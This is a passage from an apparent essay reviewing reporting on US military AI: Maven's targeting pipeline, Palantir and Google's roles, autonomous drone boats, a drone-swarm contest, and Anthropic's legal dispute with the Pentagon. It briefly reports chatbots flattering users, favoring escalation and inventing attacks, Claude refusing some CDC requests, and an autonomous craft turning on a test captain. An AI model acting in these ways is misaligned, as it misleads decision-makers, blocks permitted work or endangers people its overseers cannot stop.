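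In 2023 and 2024, the developers of the Maven Smart System showed Manson a decision cycle that had a person at six points. Software was replacing the person at three of them, and at another the person's role was becoming supervisory. A commander still made the final decision to strike, which is a real safeguard, but that decision depends on the information the earlier steps have put on the screen.

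One Army artillery targeter described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026) reports that he had been skeptical of the software before being won over, and that he could see little of why it had flagged each target. He was not necessarily being careless, since accepting most of the software's suggestions is correct if it is usually right. But an attentive reviewer and a bored one will produce nearly the same record until the software makes a mistake.

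If a single cell of 20 people, each working 12 hours a day, handled every target, it could spend about 42 minutes of one person's time on each at the average pace in Iran. At 5,000 targets a day, it would have less than three minutes for each. These are not estimates of what happened, because Central Command can spread the work over more people. But they show that, with a fixed staff, working at the capacity officials advertise leaves less time for the careful review they promise. The military has not published how long its reviews take.

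Moore replied in 2024 that operators take the risk of error seriously and that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off." This is convincing for a yellow box mistakenly placed around a tree, but less so for a building whose use has changed since someone entered it in a database, because the box is in the right place and the picture looks normal.

LLMs also make checking harder. An analyst can compare a label with the image beneath it, but to check a fluent summary, they have to read the reports it was meant to replace. Chatbots also tend to agree with the person asking, and advisers to the military have warned Manson that these tools can favor escalation. Officials told her that the military's version tests a question for such biases before it answers, but she has not seen this happen. She has met military users frustrated by chatbots that sometimes invented attacks.

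Supporters argue that the system should make mistakes easier to trace. It tags every piece of data, and headquarters can follow what operators at the front are doing much more closely than before. This could be an improvement on the paper and spreadsheets of Cukor's early career. But Central Command was already using Maven at the time of the strike that killed al-Rawi, and two years later it said nobody could tell whether AI had been involved. Either the logs did not record this or nobody connected them to the investigation, so they did not help his family.

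Another objection applies even if every target is correct. Jim Mattis, a former defense secretary, said of the Iran war that "targetry" is no substitute for strategy, and Manson agrees that AI helps only with the questions people put to it. Maven has sometimes helped with broader questions. In Ukraine, its analysis of social media for signs that local people were losing the will to fight Russia helped the Americans and Ukrainians decide where to send scarce troops and munitions.

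Stanley seems to accept part of the criticism. At the September conference where he called Maven's results "magic on the battlefield," he also said the department had underestimated how long wars would last. He said it was very good at using AI tactically but not yet good at working out what supplies it would need for a fight of 90 or 180 days.

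## Technology companies and autonomous weapons

Cukor needed private companies to build Maven, and he most wanted Google. He first tried its research laboratory DeepMind, which didn't respond, and then another research group, Google Brain, also without success. Google Cloud, a young business looking for customers, took the work. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor hoped to get from Google a set of algorithms to label objects in drone video and "a kind of Google Earth for war," a digital map showing the coordinates of what the algorithms found.

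### Google leaves

Google said publicly that its work on Maven was for non-offensive uses, but this did not satisfy the employees who protested in 2018 against the company taking any part in the business of war. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that included a promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance.

"Non-offensive" was defensible if it meant only that the software labeled objects and left people to decide what to do about them. But Cukor wanted the map so that operators could aim at the labeled objects. Manson also found that the team was trying from the beginning to put AI on drones, and maybe on missiles. She told Hendrix that the campaigners' fears were well-founded. Her evidence concerns what the Pentagon team intended. Google's executives may have understood less, although a request for a wartime map of coordinates should have given them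 some idea of the team's intentions.

Despite the protest, the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended in 2019, with a different company maintaining them. According to Kraus, this lasted until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. Microsoft and Amazon were happy to take Google's place. In 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons. By then, Manson said, many technology companies were telling employees who objected to government work that they could move to another part of the business, which satisfied some of those employees.

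### Palantir takes over

Cukor had known Palantir since about 2009, when a junior Marine introduced him to the company. Once it was clear that Google would not make his map, he called Aki Jain, one of Palantir's early engineers, and flew out to make his pitch. Palantir was reluctant because it wanted to analyze data, and Cukor seemed to be asking for a fancy screen. He persuaded the company, and over about six months it built a pilot version of what became the Maven Smart System. Palantir had competitors, but some dropped out.

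Maven came at a good time for Palantir, whose business with the Pentagon seemed to be winding down. The company had sued the Army in 2016 to win contracts, and the suit succeeded but made it enemies. One Mavenite told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life." The early work paid little but gave the company a foothold. Some of the project's documents carried Palantir's branding, and even its supporters in the Pentagon asked it to promote itself less. Cukor warned the company that officials found it arrogant. Jain then went on what he called a listening tour, though others called it an apology tour.

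Some people accused Cukor of favoring Palantir. He firmly denies it, and Manson understands that nobody ever upheld the accusation. He also never took a job there. But Manson established that he spent hours at Palantir on Friday evenings, staying so late that people working with him kept missing their trains, and she thinks he always expected the company to win. This doesn't prove wrongdoing, since Cukor had seen Palantir's software work in Afghanistan and a buyer may reasonably prefer a product he has used. But it does make the contest weaker evidence that Palantir's product was the best available, because the official running it already preferred the company and gave it a lot of his time.

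Bateman and Manson discussed the danger that a supplier the Pentagon can't do without will raise its prices or stop improving its product. That danger matters more now that every combatant command uses Maven. On the other side, one person told Manson that "eventually you've just got to pick a horse and ride it." The argument for doing so is that the military suffered for years from systems that could not exchange data, and connecting them means choosing someone to do it.

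The Pentagon faced the same choice when it bought cloud computing. It first tried to use a single provider, got into a long fight over the contract, and ended up with four. Maven would be harder to divide, since its purpose is to put everything on one screen. The Pentagon could still hold a new competition in ten years, an option Manson raised, if it controls the data and the connections between systems. If Palantir controls them, a rival would have to rebuild much of the system before it could compete. Maven had already had a smaller problem of this kind when it lost the Google algorithms because Apple bought one of its contractors.

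### Goalkeeper and Whiplash

A commander using Maven's software still makes the final decision to strike. Robert Work's other aim, "autonomy on the move," leads toward fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action after launch. Manson reported on two American projects of this kind.

Goalkeeper is an aerial drone that launches from the side of a ship. The Office of Naval Research and others developed it largely in-house, at first to defend the ship and later to go after enemy targets. Outsiders knew Goalkeeper existed, but Manson thinks nobody had reported how the military was developing and using it. The CIA took a rudimentary version to Ukraine to test the software.

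Whiplash turns jet skis into armed drone boats. Someone familiar with the project told Manson that, since the country has so many jet skis, it is "neat that we can weaponize them." An early version went to the Black Sea in support of Ukraine. One jet ski washed up on the Turkish coast, and some Pentagon officials worried that it would expose the effort. Both projects continue, but the military no longer uses those names in public.

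Jet skis have some practical advantages over warships. China can build far more warships than the United States, and American shipyards could not catch up during a crisis, but American factories make jet skis in large numbers. A swarm of cheap craft can also keep fighting after losing some of them, whereas losing one aircraft carrier would be a disaster.

The autonomy is mainly meant to counter jamming. Ukraine has used millions of drones in a single year, most of them steered by a person over a radio link that the enemy can jam. Some now trail a fiber-optic cable, but a cable from a ship is not practical across the distances of the western Pacific. A drone that can find its target on its own does not need the radio link. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads Indo-Pacific Command, has spoken of creating a "hellscape" of drones and other weapons around Taiwan to hold off a Chinese invasion for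 a month, giving other American forces time to arrive and diplomats time to work. Under President Biden, the Pentagon started a program called Replicator to buy cheap one-way attack drones for such a war.

So far the software has not been good enough. The Maven team gathered a huge amount of data on Chinese vessels and retrained its algorithms to run on drones. In the summer of 2025, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, saw video of the algorithms recognizing a Chinese destroyer, but Manson said they did so only sometimes. Small boats sit low in the water, and spray on a camera lens could make the algorithm lose the ship it was following.

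Getting the algorithms onto the drones was as hard as training them. The algorithms arrived late and had to fit many different commercial drone models, and parts of the bureaucracy fought each other over the work. The drone makers said their own computer vision was fine and they did not need Maven's. As Manson understands it, the companies had much less training data, so their confidence may not be justified.

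In a more alarming test failure, a boat was towing an autonomous craft out to sea when the craft accidentally switched into autonomous mode. It overturned the tow boat and then headed for the captain, who was in the water with a rope. The testers stopped and wrote new safety procedures. Manson acknowledges that tests exist to find such faults. But this fault did not involve telling friend from enemy, so better pictures of Chinese destroyers would not have prevented it.

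### Whether the sea is more forgiving

People involved in these programs told Manson that the military can accept more error at sea than in a city, because a weapon that misses at sea hits water instead of civilians. They imagine drawing a box on the map once war has begun. By their reasoning, merchant ships and small civilian boats would have had time to leave, so everything still inside would be hostile, and an algorithm would only need to detect that a ship was there.

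This is a good argument about weapons that miss, but a weapon can also hit a target that was misidentified. This happened on land with the van at Barisha, and could happen at sea with a ferry or fishing boat. If an algorithm can detect ships but can't tell civilian ones from military ones, the share of its attacks that hit civilian vessels will depend on how many are in the area. For example, if it attacks vessels in the box at random, about 5% of its attacks will hit civilian vessels when 5% of the vessels are civilian, and about half will when half are, even though the software is the same.

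The argument therefore depends on the box being nearly empty, which is least likely at the start of a war over Taiwan, when the weapons would matter most. Manson noted that China might use a military exercise around Taiwan as cover for an invasion, and that the United States would struggle to tell the difference. Paparo's month would then begin with little or no warning, in waters full of ordinary traffic as well as American and allied ships, which Manson said the military would have to be very careful about. The case is much stronger in a long war with a declared and cleared zone.

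### A contest for talking to swarms

In January 2026, Special Operations Command and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, announced a $100 million contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. The first of its five phases covers only software, while later phases include "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination." A defense official said the way people and machines interact would affect the swarm's "lethality and effectiveness."

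Manson found that Anthropic had entered a drone swarm contest and lost. Her Bloomberg story, which NDTV also published as *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, describes a proposal to have Claude translate a commander's intent into digital instructions and coordinate the drones. Claude would not choose targets or make weapons decisions. A person familiar with the bid said Anthropic did not think it crossed the company's red line on fully autonomous weapons, because a human could monitor the swarm and stop it. Anthropic also proposed joint research with the Pentagon on how to develop and evaluate autonomous weapons safely. The company declined to comment on the story.

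The bid is consistent with Anthropic's stated view that AI is not yet reliable enough to run such weapons, since that view allows research to make it reliable enough. But a human might not be able to stop the swarm as promised, because that requires a working link to the drones, and the main reason for making drones autonomous is that an enemy may cut the link.

The winners of the first round included SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI, even though Elon Musk had once argued against making "new tools for killing people," according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Two successful bids named OpenAI as a partner that would help turn voice commands into instructions. People familiar with the contest thought it critical to limit generative AI to this kind of translation because language models make things up, according to DroneDJ (2026). That limit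 reduces the danger but does not remove it, since a mistranslated order can also send an armed drone to the wrong place.

Google was also selected but withdrew on February 11. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The official reason was a lack of "resourcing," according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

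### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic submitted its bid during a dispute over its existing contracts. Since 2024, defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The military was content with these terms for some time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That fall, it asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

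The fullest account of the negotiations is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Manson gives the example of combining separate pieces of public data into an intimate picture of almost anyone. A promise to stay within the law does not prevent this if each step is legal.

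The Pentagon replied that it does not conduct mass domestic surveillance and already has a policy on autonomous weapons. Its larger point was that it, rather than a supplier, should make military decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," and said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. An elected government has a strong claim to make military decisions without asking a software company, and Amodei publicly agreed that they belong to the Pentagon.

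Manson told Bateman that the two sides seemed close to a deal and that the talks came down partly to the word "appropriate" in the Pentagon's policy on human judgment. That word is so loose that Anthropic had reason to want tighter terms, but these would have given it limited protection because it would have had to rely on officials to honor them. According to the court, the company had no technical means of enforcing its terms and could not directly see how the military used Claude. Manson draws the same lesson from Maven, where no supplier knew everything its tools did on classified networks.

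Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. The war with Iran began the next day with Claude still part of Maven. The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which shows that the problem of depending on a supplier extends beyond Palantir.

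Hegseth used two different laws to designate Anthropic a risk, and courts have split over them. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She found that the company had no back door into Claude once the military had installed it, and that the government now conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She stressed that the Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

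The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the designation under the other law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach," as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

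Katsas's concern has some basis. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests, but the agency was using the commercial model instead of the version for national security work, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. At the hearing, Katsas called the model unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box." If that is a reason to keep Claude out of military systems, it applies equally to the models that replaced it, and it is also a good reason to keep all of them out of fully autonomous weapons, which was half of Anthropic's position.

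On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Under the two current rulings, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain but may not forbid its contractors to deal with Anthropic elsewhere.

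### What changed after 2018

Google's employees forced the reluctant company to leave Maven, whereas Anthropic's chief executive set the limit himself, after the company had sought out classified work and told its staff about it. Google promised to stay out of weapons altogether, while Anthropic supported the use of Claude in combat and objected to one kind of weapon. Bateman concludes that the government is gradually winning this dispute, and the companies' promises support this view.

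The government responded much more harshly to Anthropic than it had to Google. Google let a contract lapse and kept its other business, but Anthropic says its designation as a defense supply risk has cost it billions of dollars. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

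In both cases, the Pentagon quickly found other suppliers. Hours after it moved against Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work that required "human responsibility for the use of force." That condition could still allow autonomous targeting, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that chose its own target. In April Google signed a deal covering "any lawful government purpose," a day after more than 580 employees had urged the company to refuse. A staff protest had ended Google's contract in 2018. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* reports that the new deal's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons are only advisory, and that the government can ask for changes to the safety settings.

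Some employees still resist, including those at OpenAI and Google who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. But if only one company refuses the work, the main effect is that another company does it, and governments would have to set any limit on the weapons themselves.

### Geneva and the new command

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called fully autonomous weapons politically unacceptable and morally repugnant, and he wanted a binding treaty against them by 2026. Manson gives a chapter of her book to the campaign for a ban. After more than a decade of talks, governments had not agreed on a definition of autonomy, and she saw no hope of a ban by 2026.

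She was right about the date. But on November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text. This is more progress than the long stalemate had suggested, but governments left open whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

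The Pentagon's latest budget request includes $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, and the department is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programs together. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets a target for the command to start work by October 1, 2027. If both timetables hold, the command will have been operating for about a year when the experts in Geneva finish their draft.
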